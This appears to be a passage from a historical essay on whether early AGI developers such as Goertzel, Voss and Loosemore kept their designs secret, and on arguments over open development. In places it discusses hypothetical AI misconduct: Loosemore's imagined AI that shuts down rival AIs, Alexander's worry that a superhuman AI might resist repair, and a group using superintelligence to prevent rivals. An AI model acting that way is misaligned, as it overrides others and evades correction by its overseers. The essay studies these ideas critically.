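Goertzel wasn't especially secretive by temperament. In August 2002, during an argument about how AIs would write programs, he pasted in the opening of a chapter from the private manuscript (Goertzel 2002, *project COSA*). The chapter was about a language for Novamente systems to communicate with one another, which the team had devised but not built. Over the next few years he presented several overviews of the architecture at conferences. By the time of the Easter egg paper, an outsider could read Moshe Looks's doctoral thesis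 on the evolutionary learning method and a paper on some of the mathematics behind the logic.

That discloses quite a lot, though not enough to rebuild the system. Goertzel wrote in a footnote that building Novamente was slow partly because the team had to define and test many details that the design did not fully specify. Even someone who had signed the agreement could not have read those details, because nobody had worked them out yet.

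The full account of Novamente's design stayed close to completion without being finished. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) told the SL4 mailing list in December 2004 that he had six of 29 chapters left to revise and that the manuscript had become three books. A colleague had just announced that they were due out in 2005. In a draft of *The Hidden Pattern*, a book about his philosophy of mind, Goertzel (2006) left the technical details to two other books in progress, one of them *Engineering General Intelligence*. Even the philosophical draft was marked "confidential, do not distribute", though authors often mark drafts that way.

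The December 2004 message also included part of the manuscript's conclusion, in which Goertzel answered objections from people who had read early drafts. He was interested only in critics who thought some AGI design could work, and they had four main complaints.

Some said the design had too many parts to coordinate. Goertzel agreed that it was complicated, but said that every simpler design he had found seemed unworkable, and that the brain was complicated too. Others thought he had built in too many rules and should let the system organise itself through learning. He liked that idea in principle but didn't think it feasible with realistic amounts of time, memory and processing power, and he noted that the brain also seems to have a lot built in. Critics also said that logic should emerge from simpler processes instead of being programmed. He replied that Novamente used its probabilistic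 logic for those simpler processes too, and that the mathematics was not very different from a common account of how connections between brain cells strengthen.

The remaining complaint was that logic and evolutionary learning were too weak and the system needed a better learning algorithm. Goertzel noted that nobody could say what that algorithm was. He thought his two methods would be enough if combining them more deeply let the system learn programs of 500 to 1,000 elements. This was his best answer because it could be tested. His comparisons with the brain were weaker, because they show that an intelligent system can be complicated but not that a particular complicated system is likely to be intelligent.

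In hindsight, the critics who wanted more learning and fewer built-in rules had the stronger case. The leading AI systems today are large neural networks that learn most of what they can do from data. Goertzel may still have been right about the computers of 2004.

Goertzel wrote the message partly to help his nonprofit institute raise $80,000, so that Novamente could control a character in a simulated world by the end of 2005. He complained that consulting paid for AGI research much too slowly. He posted the objections and his replies to show that the project deserved support, so the objections are probably not the harshest that readers raised. Still, the exchange shows that a developer can get useful criticism by giving drafts to selected readers, without publishing the design.

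### Investors who could not follow the design

A year later, Goertzel (2005) wrote in *A General Theory of the Development of Forms*, a blog post of 8 December, that the high-level design was basically complete, but he was still writing it up. Six days earlier, he had blogged about a problem that finishing the write-up might not have solved.

Goertzel had spent that day trying to explain to medical researchers the methods that Biomind, his other company, used to analyse genetic data. The methods were already running in stable software and everyone on the Biomind team understood them, but the researchers found them very hard to follow. Goertzel thought the Novamente design was ten to a hundred times subtler, and that nobody else, even on the Novamente team, had appreciated most of its subtlety.

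A couple of weeks earlier, he had talked at length with some potential investors in Novamente, but they made no serious offer. He thought one of several reasons was that the design was too complex for them to grasp easily, and he was willing to bet that they would have invested if he had been able to show them a simple path to AGI. He joked that he might be doomed to "Babbagedom", after Charles Babbage, the Victorian inventor who never finished his mechanical computer.

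The investors could question Goertzel for as long as they liked, so if they still couldn't follow the design, publishing it would not have helped them. But they may have understood it and doubted that it would work, and an inventor is badly placed to tell the difference. His remark about his own team is harder to dismiss, because it didn't flatter the project. If he was right, only he could check whether the design made sense as a whole, and he could hardly be a neutral judge of it.

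### The change of 2008

The Singularity Institute's executive director, Emerson (2008), announced in *February 2008 Update* that the Institute was sponsoring the Open Cognition Framework, or OpenCog, an open-source platform for building AGI. Goertzel led OpenCog with David Hart, the Institute's Director of Open Source Projects. The Institute paid for one full-time programmer, Gustavo Gama, and for Pitt, who worked part-time. Google paid eleven students to work on OpenCog projects that summer.

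Novamente contributed staff to OpenCog and a significant part of the initial code, which programmers had modified from Novamente's own system. The firm wanted more people working on powerful AI than a small company could employ, according to *OpenCog*, an article on the project from about 2009. The developers released the code in instalments. The front page of OpenCog's wiki, *The Open Cognition Project*, listed the AtomSpace, which stored the network of Atoms, and the CogServer, which ran the learning programs and scheduled their work. It also listed programs for evolutionary learning, probabilistic logic and processing English.

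The two reasons Goertzel had given in 2002 now mattered less. The Institute was supplying people to manage an open-source project, so his own team no longer had to find all the time for it. The licence could address the worry about investors. In April, Hart (2008) told the developers in *OpenCog repositories* that the Affero General Public License was the best option so far. Anyone who changes a program under this licence and lets the public use it, even only as an online service, has to offer those users the changed code. Hart wanted an exception to allow plug-ins under other open-source licences.

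Hart also proposed that contributors share copyright in their code with the Institute, which could then issue separate licences for proprietary use to "Novamente LLC and other companies". Anyone could still read the core of OpenCog, but a volunteer's work could end up in a closed-source product. Many companies that sell open-source software make similar arrangements, and Novamente might well have released less without one. Hart was still asking for comments on his proposals, but the project did adopt the Affero licence.

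Opening the design took more work than choosing a licence, because much of the documentation was on a private wiki. In May 2008 Pitt copied a few paragraphs about types of Atom to the public site, then stopped to ask whether there was a copyright problem. Goertzel (2008) replied, "No issues". In another message during the move, Goertzel was warned that volunteers would give up before contributing anything if the knowledge was too hard to acquire. Hart (2008) announced the design itself on 6 August in *OpenCog Prime Wikibook and Roadmap*. OpenCog Prime was the version of Goertzel's AGI design that would run on the new platform.

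The platform was a slightly awkward fit for the design. The Institute promised to welcome "a liberal variety of new and replacement components", including entirely different architectures. But in the Easter egg paper, Goertzel had said that an AGI made by connecting components from several independent teams was unlikely to succeed. He thought the designer had to plan each part in detail for its effect on the whole. Volunteers could still improve the database or the interface without understanding the whole design, but they would have had trouble improving how the system thought. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2001, when he said an AGI needed a tightly knit team.

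Sponsors were also hard to keep. By October 2010, Goertzel wrote, the Institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. In *what would it take to move rapidly*, written that month, Goertzel (2010) expected funding for a handful of people to work on an OpenCog application for two years. Some graduate students at Xiamen University were using the software to control robots, and Novamente could pay for small improvements when a client's project needed them. Almost everyone he mentioned was a student or had funding. Opening the code had not attracted enough volunteers to replace a paid team.

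### The dispute over missing components

Around 2011, a LessWrong user called Louie wrote that he had tried to contribute to OpenCog and found "huge components" missing because they were still proprietary parts of Novamente. He said that nobody could compile or run the released code, and that Goertzel was refusing to release the missing parts until someone paid him.

One of OpenCog's leaders called the accusations spurious, saying that the wiki had detailed instructions for compiling the code and that the team had released all the major features as it cleaned them up during 2008 and 2009. Another developer said that OpenCog needed no proprietary additions and was better and cleaner than the Novamente code it came from.

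Louie turned out to be describing a copy he had downloaded in November 2009. According to comments in that copy, some pieces were missing because Novamente had not yet released them. He had not asked the developers for help because he expected condescending replies from people whose own versions worked. The leader acknowledged that closed-source projects had supplied additions to OpenCog over time, but said the core had always compiled and run without them. Some interesting features of Novamente were never moved to OpenCog. Programmers had written them in a hurry for commercial contracts, and it was easier to write them again than to clean them up.

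Louie was therefore right that parts had been missing in 2009, and some of Novamente's features were still missing when he complained. He was probably wrong that the rest was useless. Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) reported that a student had helped port OpenCog to MacOS, which suggests that the code could be compiled. By 2011 people were using it to run a virtual pet and to control a robot in a Chinese laboratory. It wasn't easy to use, though. The second developer admitted that the pet needed both Linux and Windows, and that the tools for writing a new character were "really tough to understand".

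Louie offered no evidence for the charge of hostage-taking. The suspicion was understandable, since Goertzel had said in 2002 that money might persuade him to open the project, and the September 2008 profile of him still described Novamente's engine as proprietary. But the developers' explanation, that the code was too messy to release, is common in software and plausible. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the code was unready or the company was holding it back. The developers could have prevented most of the argument by listing what was still in Novamente and why.

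### Who could assess the published design

*Engineering General Intelligence*, by Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller, came out in 2014, twelve years after Goertzel described his 300-page manuscript to SL4. The developers had expected to have OpenCog Prime in print by 2010. The first volume was roughly a plan for reaching AGI, and the second described the design in about 700 pages. Goertzel also made a pre-print available.

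A LessWrong reader posted a link to the book under the heading *Engineering General Intelligence (the OpenCog/CogPrime book)*. One commenter asked how it compared with the best AGI research, and whether people could discuss that on LessWrong. The commenter saw little ability there to examine the design and say that it would fail because of a known technical problem, that it resembled something successful, or that one part was worth studying even if the rest was junk. The commenter thought trade secrets explained some of the silence about AI companies' work, but that readers showed little awareness even of methods anyone could look up.

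Another commenter called OpenCog a heavyweight in a small field, and was dismayed that a community so concerned with Friendly AI wasn't interested in how someone might build an AGI. A third asked for a shorter summary. Nobody in the discussion criticised a specific part of the design. The private readers of 2004 had given more specific criticism, even as Goertzel reported it.

LessWrong was a site for people who liked philosophy, so the discussion doesn't show that nobody could assess the book. But assessing it would have taken a long time. In 2002 Goertzel had expected recruits, who hoped to work on the system, to need a couple of months just to read the documentation. Few outsiders would spend that long on a design that had not yet done anything remarkable. They could have judged an impressive demonstration much faster, and Goertzel had been hoping to show one to investors.

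### The project in 2026

In 2002 Goertzel thought his team could finish and test Novamente in three to five years, or in one to two years if another five to ten excellent people joined. He never got the full-time team he wanted, so his estimate was never fairly tested, but after more than two decades of work he has not built the AGI he described.

Goertzel still listed himself as the leader of OpenCog in *Goertzel CV May 2021*. Since then his group has concentrated on OpenCog Hyperon, a rewrite of the platform with its own programming language. Much of the work takes place at SingularityNET, an organisation he co-founded in 2017 that raised money by selling a cryptocurrency. Hyperon remains a research project. Its code and the theory behind it are public, while the companies with the most capable AI systems publish much less about how they built them.

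## The AGI designs Peter Voss and Richard Loosemore kept private

Goertzel took twelve years to publish his design. Peter Voss and Richard Loosemore, who worked in the same small field, each published an outline but kept the mechanism private. Voss said plainly that his company owned it. Loosemore eventually said that he could not explain why his design was safe without revealing what made it powerful, which is a harder reason to judge.

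### What Voss published in 2002

In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described a prototype that his company, Adaptive A.I. Inc., was building. He wrote the essay as a chapter for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007. Near the beginning, he warned that "certain algorithmic details are omitted for reasons of proprietary ownership". He didn't mention misuse, although he expected such a system to understand its own design one day and deliberately improve it.

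The prototype had three parts. "Probes" let it sense and act, at first in a simulated two-dimensional world. A central core stored everything it learned in one network of nodes and links. Control software ran the learning programs and adjusted settings, such as how much noise to tolerate. The system learned by storing patterns as it encountered them, each with a margin for variation. If a new pattern fell within the margin of an old one, the system merged them by shifting the old one slightly, which Voss called "nudging". Ideally, a system that saw the same red ball in several kinds of light would end up with one flexible pattern for it instead of a separate rigid one for each kind of light.

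Readers can check much of what Voss wrote. He cited the published methods he borrowed from, including Growing Neural Gas, in which a network adds nodes where the data require them, and lazy learning, in which a program stores examples and doesn't generalise until it has a question to answer. Readers can also dispute his theory that language and logic need only modest additions to an animal's learning ability. Voss criticised other projects at the same theoretical level. In a section written with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, he argued that Novamente's programmers had built in too much high-level reasoning, so its symbols might have no connection to anything the system had experienced. Outsiders could not settle that, or Goertzel's claim six months earlier to be well ahead of both men.

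The main learning method was a "proprietary adaptation" of lazy learning, which Voss did not describe. He also did not explain which "various criteria" the system used to identify and delete unimportant patterns, or how it set its margins. If the margins are too wide, the system confuses the ball with an apple, and if they are too narrow, it treats every glimpse of the ball as a new object. Voss said his key innovation was to select and combine established techniques, so the secret algorithms may have been less important than they sound, but a combination also depends on details of this kind.

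Voss proposed three tests. In one, the system would watch a simulated building and learn to tell normal conditions from minor and major disturbances. In another, it would obey voice commands to move an "eye" and name at least a hundred objects. In the third, it would explore a maze full of helpful and harmful things. He gave no results, and he conceded that other programs had done all these tasks many times. His system would differ by doing them without any task-specific programming. Even good scores would not have proved this, because readers could not know what the programmers had put in beforehand. Voss could have run a fair test without revealing the algorithms by letting a visitor bring a task his team had never seen.

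### What "The Secret is Out" discloses

More than twenty years later, Voss's post *The Secret is Out* described how his company was building AGI. The post is undated but seems to come from late 2025 or early 2026. Despite its title, it is mostly a business history and a plan.

According to Voss, the commercial version of the technology had earned more than $100 million. The company had a prototype around 2019 that gave some impressive demonstrations, but then turned to call centres and added many hand-written rules to make the product reliable. Just over a year before the post, it removed those rules, restored vision, and began teaching the remaining system as one would teach a child. About half of the 12-person team were "AI Psychologists", who wrote the lessons and tests. Voss claimed that the system had roughly the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten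 person-years of effort and no spending on cloud computing for training. He thought it could reach adult level in 18 to 24 months with about 50 more people, and he was looking for a strategic partner.

The post describes the mechanism in less detail than the 2002 essay. Voss listed pattern learning, matching, prediction, association, memory, imitation and some learning from reward, and said the system did not use backpropagation, the error-correcting method behind today's leading AI systems. That list would fit many designs, and he published no algorithms, code or sample lessons with it.

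The claim about a child's abilities is the easiest to test. Voss wrote that the company checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, but he didn't name the tests or give any scores. "Four-year-old level" is ambiguous, since a program might know a four-year-old's vocabulary and still be unable to follow a simple story. The finished system is meant to run on a single ordinary computer, so it should not be expensive to let an independent child psychologist test it for an afternoon. Outsiders would learn far more from that than from the roadmap, and the company would reveal very little to competitors.

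Voss also promised to release the technology publicly once the company had fully validated it as safe and reliable. He did not say who would validate it, or whether people would be able to see how it works or only use it. He thought no fundamental problems remained, only engineering that more staff could finish. An investor would need to see the mechanism before believing that, and could presumably do so under a confidentiality agreement. Voss has consistently treated the design as property, and that is his reason for keeping it secret.

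### Loosemore's argument about complexity

Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who later taught mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York State, was arguing on SL4 by the summer of 2005. That August, in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005), he described an AI with an intellect and an underlying, separate motivation system that determined what the intellect found pleasurable. He asked readers to imagine that its only built-in motive was curiosity. It would study its own blueprint and realise that it could make itself enjoy anything. He thought it would see that some motives, including complete indifference, risked eventually wiping out all sentient life, and so be slightly inclined to choose compassion. It would then shut down rival AIs until it could redesign their motives too.

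List member Brian Atkins objected that an AI built only to want paperclips would have no reason to override that goal, however well it understood itself. Loosemore answered that he sometimes shouted at his son under stress, regretted it, and would switch off his anger for good if he could. He said this wish came from self-knowledge alone, not another motive. That is hard to accept, because a father who regrets shouting presumably cares about his son, and caring is a motive. Anyone could find this weakness without seeing a design. But Loosemore also assumed that intellect and motivation are separate. He said that as a cognitive scientist he had reasons to think this division necessary, but he put off explaining them.

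In September Loosemore turned to what was wrong with other people's designs. Yudkowsky had asked him for one useful technical result from "chaos theory", which Loosemore had not been talking about. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) replied that he had despaired of describing his view exactly "short of writing an entire book", and that he now had no idea what Yudkowsky thought he had meant. He attempted a short version and asked readers to meet him half way.

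The argument begins with systems made of many simple parts that adapt and influence one another. Most behave chaotically, and some quickly freeze. A few show orderly large-scale patterns that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules for the parts. Loosemore called these few systems "Complex" with a capital C. His example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its simple rules produce shapes that travel across the grid, and other shapes that make the travelling ones. He believed that no formula could derive a list of all such shapes from the rules.

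Loosemore thought AGI designers were ignoring this. They wanted a system that reasoned well as a whole, so they gave its parts a small version of good reasoning, such as Bayesian inference, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. He thought such a system might work for a while on knowledge its programmers had supplied, then gradually stop working once it had to learn for itself. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit well enough until the tiler has covered a large area. He concluded that if working AGI is Complex in this sense, nobody can absolutely guarantee that it will be Friendly, though he did not rule out weaker "indications" of Friendliness.

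His conclusion about guarantees doesn't follow. A designer needs to predict only one system, and can choose one that is easy to analyse, even if there is no general method for predicting what every set of rules will do. Hobbyists have built patterns in the Game of Life that work as computers, and they can explain why each part works. Loosemore had a stronger case when he warned that a learning system might not be easy to analyse. Engineers know exactly how training adjusts each connection in today's large neural networks, but they still can't derive from that what the finished system will do.

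### How the quarrel grew

Loosemore predicted that his short version would bring "yet another spate of line-by-line misconstruals", and within a day he complained of one. He had compared the Bayesians to the ancient astronomers who explained the planets' motions with circles upon circles and could always add another if the data didn't fit. Yudkowsky answered that the ellipses of later astronomy are better because they are simpler, and challenged him to name one subtlety of intelligence that Bayesian theory could not describe given infinite computing power.

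In his reply of 8 September, Loosemore said he had never claimed that there was one. He argued that real computers are finite, and that a practical system whose overall behaviour resembled its local rules would be extremely unusual among complex systems. If the Bayesians thought they could build one, he said, they should show it working. So Yudkowsky's challenge missed the argument. But Loosemore had not addressed Yudkowsky's earlier statement that he used Bayesian theory to measure intelligence, much as an engineer measures lift before building an aeroplane, and not to describe the machinery. If that was Yudkowsky's position, he had not made the jump from global to local that Loosemore accused him of. A book, or even a few pages on one particular design, might have cleared this up.

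Loosemore said he believed there were other ways to build AGI, but he refused to discuss them until people understood his criticism, and he said he would not explain the basics again. At this point he was holding the alternatives back to make readers agree with his criticism first, not because of danger, even though the alternatives might have persuaded them.

Loosemore relented somewhat in October. He proposed software for quickly building many different AI systems, so that researchers could change the local mechanisms and see how the whole system changed. They could also put small systems with different motives into simple virtual worlds, threaten them, and look for signs of breakdown. Michael Wilson, an AI designer with a background in commercial software, wrote in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005) that researchers had been trying this kind of thing for two decades, and that Loosemore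 was attacking a form of logic-based AI that almost nobody on the list still defended. Wilson allowed that Loosemore "probably" had new specifics, but he thought the important part of the proposal was which local mechanisms to try. Loosemore had not given any, so his outline looked to Wilson like everybody else's.

Wilson also thought that experimenting with an AGI's motives by trial and error "will probably get everyone killed". In their next exchange, Loosemore protested, "That is not what I said," and Wilson answered that Loosemore's assertion implied it.

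By 2006 the quarrel had moved to psychology. Yudkowsky had posted part of a book chapter about an experiment in which students read a description of a politically active woman called Linda. Of 142 students, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In May, *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006) began a dispute over what this proved. Loosemore suggested that people naturally take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, and so give a sensible answer to a slightly different question. He added that an AGI researcher who thinks of the mind as a faulty probability calculator may not notice the cleverer things it does.

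On 25 August Yudkowsky replied that experimenters had ruled out this explanation long ago and that Loosemore did not know the literature. Loosemore had named several psychologists who he said disagreed with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names and found no work in the relevant field. The following evening, Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, reposted his old arguments to the list in at least nine parts, several of them within about four minutes. The second part repeated the complexity argument from his message of 7 September 2005, including his refusal to discuss his own approach. He added a postscript saying he wasn't claiming that a Bayesian AGI must be Complex, only that the signs pointed overwhelmingly that way. This claim was much easier to defend, and making it a year earlier might have avoided some of the dispute. In the ninth part, Loosemore repeated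 his argument about Linda.

Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from SL4 that month. People were still disputing the ban in 2012, when Loosemore told LessWrong readers that it came just after he had offered to let an outside expert settle the argument. Muehlhauser said dishonest messages had led to the ban, which Loosemore denied. Another member of the old list remembered Yudkowsky dismissing Loosemore as a troll instead of addressing his arguments, and said traffic on SL4 dropped for months afterwards. One reader suggested that Loosemore post his technical criticism under a false name, with no credentials and no mention of the feud. This was sensible advice, because by then most of the discussion was about his conduct and very little was about AI.

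### When safety and power come from the same mechanism

In a later comment on LessWrong, Loosemore gave a different reason for saying so little about his design. He said he had first tried to explain such systems in 2005, met with hostility, and kept working on them. The mechanisms that made the motivation system safer, he said, also made the rest of the AGI extremely powerful. He could hardly discuss the safety without discussing the powerful design, so he published some details in papers and kept most of the design "under wraps".

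The comment does give some idea of what he had in mind. He referred readers to early work on neural networks by James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, and to Jumbo, a program by Douglas Hofstadter that solves anagrams. In such systems, many weak influences act at once and the system settles on whatever satisfies most of them. People do something similar when they read the same scrawl as an H in one word and an A in another. If an AI's regard for people consisted of thousands of such influences, one faulty rule might not overturn it. Loosemore had said in 2012 that motives of the kind he favoured "might" be extremely stable.

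One mechanism could plausibly provide both safety and power, and alignment researchers later ran into the same dilemma. But secrecy isn't obviously the answer. If the two are inseparable, anyone who copies the power also gets the safety, and the world might be better off if careless developers used this design instead of their own. The dilemma is serious only if someone can take the power without the safety. That might well be possible here, because a system that holds firmly to good motives would presumably hold just as firmly to bad ones. Loosemore would have had to say which of these he feared, and he could have done that without describing the mechanism.

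The works he recommended also weaken the case for secrecy, because he said they already contained much of the core technology. If the dangerous idea is in them, withholding the rest protected very little, and if it isn't, readers can't use them to judge whether the design is safe. He also said he was still looking for a way to write a publishable paper, so some of the delay may have come from ordinary difficulty in writing.

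A safety claim about an unpublished design deserves some credence, because a competent person's word is worth something, and enough of Loosemore's general idea was public for readers to judge how likely it was. A LessWrong commenter took a stricter view in an argument against Yudkowsky, saying that people who claim they must censor something for the public good, and offer only their reputation in support, provide no evidence about their real aims. But it would be reckless to let someone run a powerful AI on the strength of their word and a general idea, and a developer who wants permission to do so has to provide the evidence.

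Loosemore argued in 2005 that nobody can work out how a Complex system will behave from the rules for its parts. If so, he couldn't know that his motivation system was safe just by understanding its mechanism. He would have to build it and observe its behavior. The small virtual worlds he proposed in October 2005 were a reasonable way to start, and he could have published how the test systems behaved without publishing how they worked. Those results would be limited, since by his reasoning a larger system might behave quite differently. He could also have shown the design privately to an outside expert, as he had been willing to do with the argument about Linda.

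### One architect or several

Some designers kept their work private because they doubted that other people could follow it. In 2005, on a small mailing list for people who hoped to build seed AI, Wilson wrote that AGI was very hard to understand and "extremely difficult to explain". He thought people could not divide it into modules and each build one knowing only how it connected to the others. He had tried to design an AGI with other people and found that collaboration didn't work for anything substantial, at least while the field was so young. He would not be surprised if the first AGI came from "one mad genius", perhaps with a team to carry out instructions and build the less important parts.

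Justin Corwin (2005), in *Fwd: Introduction*, copied this to SL4 and disagreed. He could think of nobody who had produced both an innovative theory and the complex final design of anything important. His main example was Google, whose two founders had the original idea. Other people designed the cluster of computers it ran on, the file system that held its database, and the software that let it answer quickly, and their work shaped the company in ways the founders had not planned. Corwin also thought that a person working alone was "simply too prone to conceptual mistakes and self induced theory blocks", and that people get stuck or drift towards the problems they find more interesting.

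The Google example doesn't fully answer Wilson's point. He was talking about the stage when nothing works yet, and Google's founders already had a working search engine before others rebuilt it on a huge scale. But Corwin was right about mistakes, and they are more dangerous if Wilson's view is correct. If a design is nearly impossible to explain, hardly anyone can correct its architect, and he may take other people's confusion as a sign of how advanced his ideas are.

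Corwin was asking for more colleagues, not for publication, and a company can hire colleagues while keeping its secrets. His email signature pointed to what was apparently Voss's company, and Voss had claimed in 2002 that a deliberately engineered AGI would be easier for several teams to work on at once. By the time of "The Secret is Out", most of Voss's twelve people had been on the project for eight years or more. A group like that will catch many of its leader's slips but is less likely to notice a wrong assumption that everyone accepted on joining.

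## Arguments over whether open development makes AGI safer

Voss and Loosemore each decided for themselves what to keep private. By 2003, members of the Extropians list were arguing about the separate question of whether everyone else is safer when developers publish. That August, Anders Sandberg (2003), a Swedish researcher who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, tried to work out in *Re: Is this safe/prudent ?* when people who believed in seed AI should keep quiet about it.

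### When a believer in seed AI should stay quiet

Sandberg's answer depended on whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, whether it would have to be large and complex before it could start, and how powerful people would think it was. He combined these into eight scenarios, then set aside the four in which rapid self-improvement is impossible.

If a small program is enough for a seed AI, a few clever or lucky people could build one in a cellar. Sandberg expected that if the public became convinced this was possible and dangerous, governments would treat AI research like homemade bioweapons. "Expect marines kicking in doors," he wrote. On this reasoning, someone who believes a small program is enough should publicize the danger only if they want the raids. If they trust themselves to build the AI properly, they should work in secret and hope to finish first. If they think AI is almost certainly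 safe, or would disrupt the world only a little, they should give away source code to speed up progress.

If the first AGI program has to be very complex, amateurs have little chance, and the contest is between projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Someone who believes this should go public if they approve of the big project and expect to join it, or if they have a reasonable chance of winning with a rival one. Otherwise they should stay quiet. Sandberg thought releasing source code would make little difference in this case, beyond letting knowledgeable people criticise it.

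Sandberg concluded that believers in seed AI would mostly say little, and that some people were probably working on it in secret. If so, outsiders can't learn much from a developer's silence, because a reckless developer who trusts only himself has the same reason to hide as a careful one. Sandberg was also advising individuals on how to get the outcome they wanted, which may not be best for everyone else.

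The most capable AI systems today need enormous computing power to train, so they are closer to his big-project case. By his reasoning, publishing their code would be fairly harmless. But he did not consider trained weights, which can give a small group the finished product of a big project.

### The case for openness

*Open Source AI* (Hibbard, 2008), presented at the first AGI conference, makes a general case for openness. Most people can't write laws or run a large company, so they depend on agents who do it for them. Agents may serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they do. Hibbard argued that superhuman AI would affect everyone so deeply that its designers and funders are agents of all humanity, "whether they like it or not". He concluded that the public must be able to see their work, including the design.

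This is a good argument for openness about who controls a project and what the AI is for. It is a weaker argument for publishing the design, because the public can supervise most people who act for them without seeing everything. Shareholders, for example, rely on auditors to examine a company's accounts. Most people couldn't read an AI's code, so they would have to rely on experts, who could inspect the design without it being published.

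Hibbard's other main argument does require a published design. Yudkowsky wanted to prove that an AI would stay friendly as it changed itself. Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he wanted only to prove that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. If no guarantee is possible, he wrote, the next best protection is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if someone finds a proof, it may contain mistakes, or the program may not meet the proof's assumptions, and outside readers can check for both.

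That argument holds whoever is right about proofs, but it depends on people reading the design. OpenCog published its design and got few detailed criticisms from outsiders. Hibbard's evidence came from Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions that he had made open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and strangers were surprisingly generous and helpful. He admitted that this was anecdotal, and misusing such a program would not do much harm in any case.

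He argued that competent, well-meaning people should counter misuse by building AI faster than malicious people could and using it to stop harmful AIs. He expected democratic governments to win an open race because they control more technological resources than anyone else. He also expected them to have time, because progress would be gradual up to human level, and even then an AI might need years or decades to learn from experience before its intelligence grew explosively. If he was wrong about the timing, the plan would fail, because a rival could finish before democratic governments had time to use their greater resources.

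Hibbard also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details governments have arguably been right to keep secret. He argued that the few people who control those weapons have little to gain from using them, since doing so would destroy productive capacity and their own legitimacy. A small group with a superintelligent AI, however, could use it selfishly, grow stronger, and prevent anyone else from building one. This is a serious reason to fear a monopoly, but it doesn't show that giving everyone the design would be safe.

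Goertzel and Pitt were more cautious in 2012. They doubted that anyone could guarantee a Friendly AGI, so they proposed nine ways to improve the odds. They thought open development was probably safer, but admitted that they couldn't weigh the arguments rigorously. They distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, and pointed out that such groups can't reliably keep a dangerous AGI safe because outsiders may seize it by force, the leaders may become corrupt, or a member may defect.

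They also pointed out that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because people who join terrorist groups can rarely turn advanced research into a working system. That is reassuring about published theories, but much less so about a finished program that anyone can run.

Goertzel and Pitt wrote that some of their nine proposals depended on open development, without marking which. Four seem the likeliest:

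- **Linking AGI to the "Global Brain".** This was their term for the people, computers and information that the internet connects. Many people would teach the AGI ethics at once, for example by meeting characters it controlled in online games.
- **Finding agreement between people with opposed values.** They wanted online tools for long, difficult discussions, modelled on meetings in South Africa at which opponents imagined possible futures together in detail. The results would help to set the AGI's goals.
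- **Building a community of AGIs.** If one began to behave badly, the others would correct it, which would be easier if they could inspect one another's thoughts. Volunteers might run copies on their own computers.
- **Developing ethical theory alongside the software.** Researchers would revise their ideas about safety at each stage, using what they had learned from the latest system.

Only some of this needs open source. A company can invite millions of people to teach an AI whose code it keeps secret, although they can't check what it did with their lessons. Revising the theory doesn't require the code either, if the developer publishes enough about how the system behaves. The volunteer network most plausibly needs openness, but Goertzel and Pitt warned that a volunteer could deliberately feed an AGI harmful knowledge. They compared the network to Bitcoin, which works as long as most participants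 follow the rules. They also conceded that a community of AGIs offers no protection if one suddenly becomes far more intelligent than the rest.

### Alexander's objection

In December 2015 the founders of OpenAI promised to make their work available to everyone. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) wrote that this could be disastrous. He compared this to a scenario in which idealists in the 1920s, fearing that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, invent one that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and both hemispheres are gone within a week.

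An interviewer had asked OpenAI's founders whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Alexander was less worried about this, because he thought that controlling a superintelligence at all would be a greater success than anyone could reasonably expect. He worried instead about Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and doesn't think about safety. Dr. Good tests her AI for as long as it takes, so she loses any fair race. Her best hope is that the top researchers join her and give her a large lead. But if she publishes her discoveries as she makes them, Dr. Amoral can use them to build an AI and switch it on while she is still testing hers. A critic of sharing AGI source code had made much the same point in 2010.

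Alexander stated two assumptions. The first was a hard takeoff. He wrote that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. He thought AI might pass through the human range just as abruptly, perhaps mainly by growing larger. The second was that a powerful AI would be very hard to control. Testing an AI as clever as a cow would show little about how it would behave at superhuman level, when it had many more options and might resist repair.

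Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach made more sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. Even then, he didn't think avoiding a monopoly was worth much risk. He argued that people had once been terrified of Microsoft before competitors overtook it, and that governments could break up an AI company that became too powerful. None of the bad outcomes he could imagine under slow progress seemed comparable to human extinction.

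Alexander was probably too relaxed about monopoly, since the government he relied on to break one up could want the AI for itself. His point about Dr. Amoral is much stronger, but it depends on how much the published design costs to use. Anyone could afford the bomb in his story. If an AI takes a huge data centre to build and run, only a few organisations could exploit a published design, though one of them might still be careless. He also assumed that Dr. Good would know when her AI was safe. If she is mistaken and nobody else has seen the design, her caution may not help.

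### The replies of 2016

Early in 2016, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues (2016), in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to sign a petition for openness about what AI is used for and how it works. The idea of giving everyone AGI designs alarmed many commenters. On the petition's mailing list, Victoria pointed out that even OpenAI allowed itself an exception (Victoria and Hibbard, 2016, *Getting the word out about the petition*). One of OpenAI's researchers had told an interviewer, "We are not obligated to share everything".

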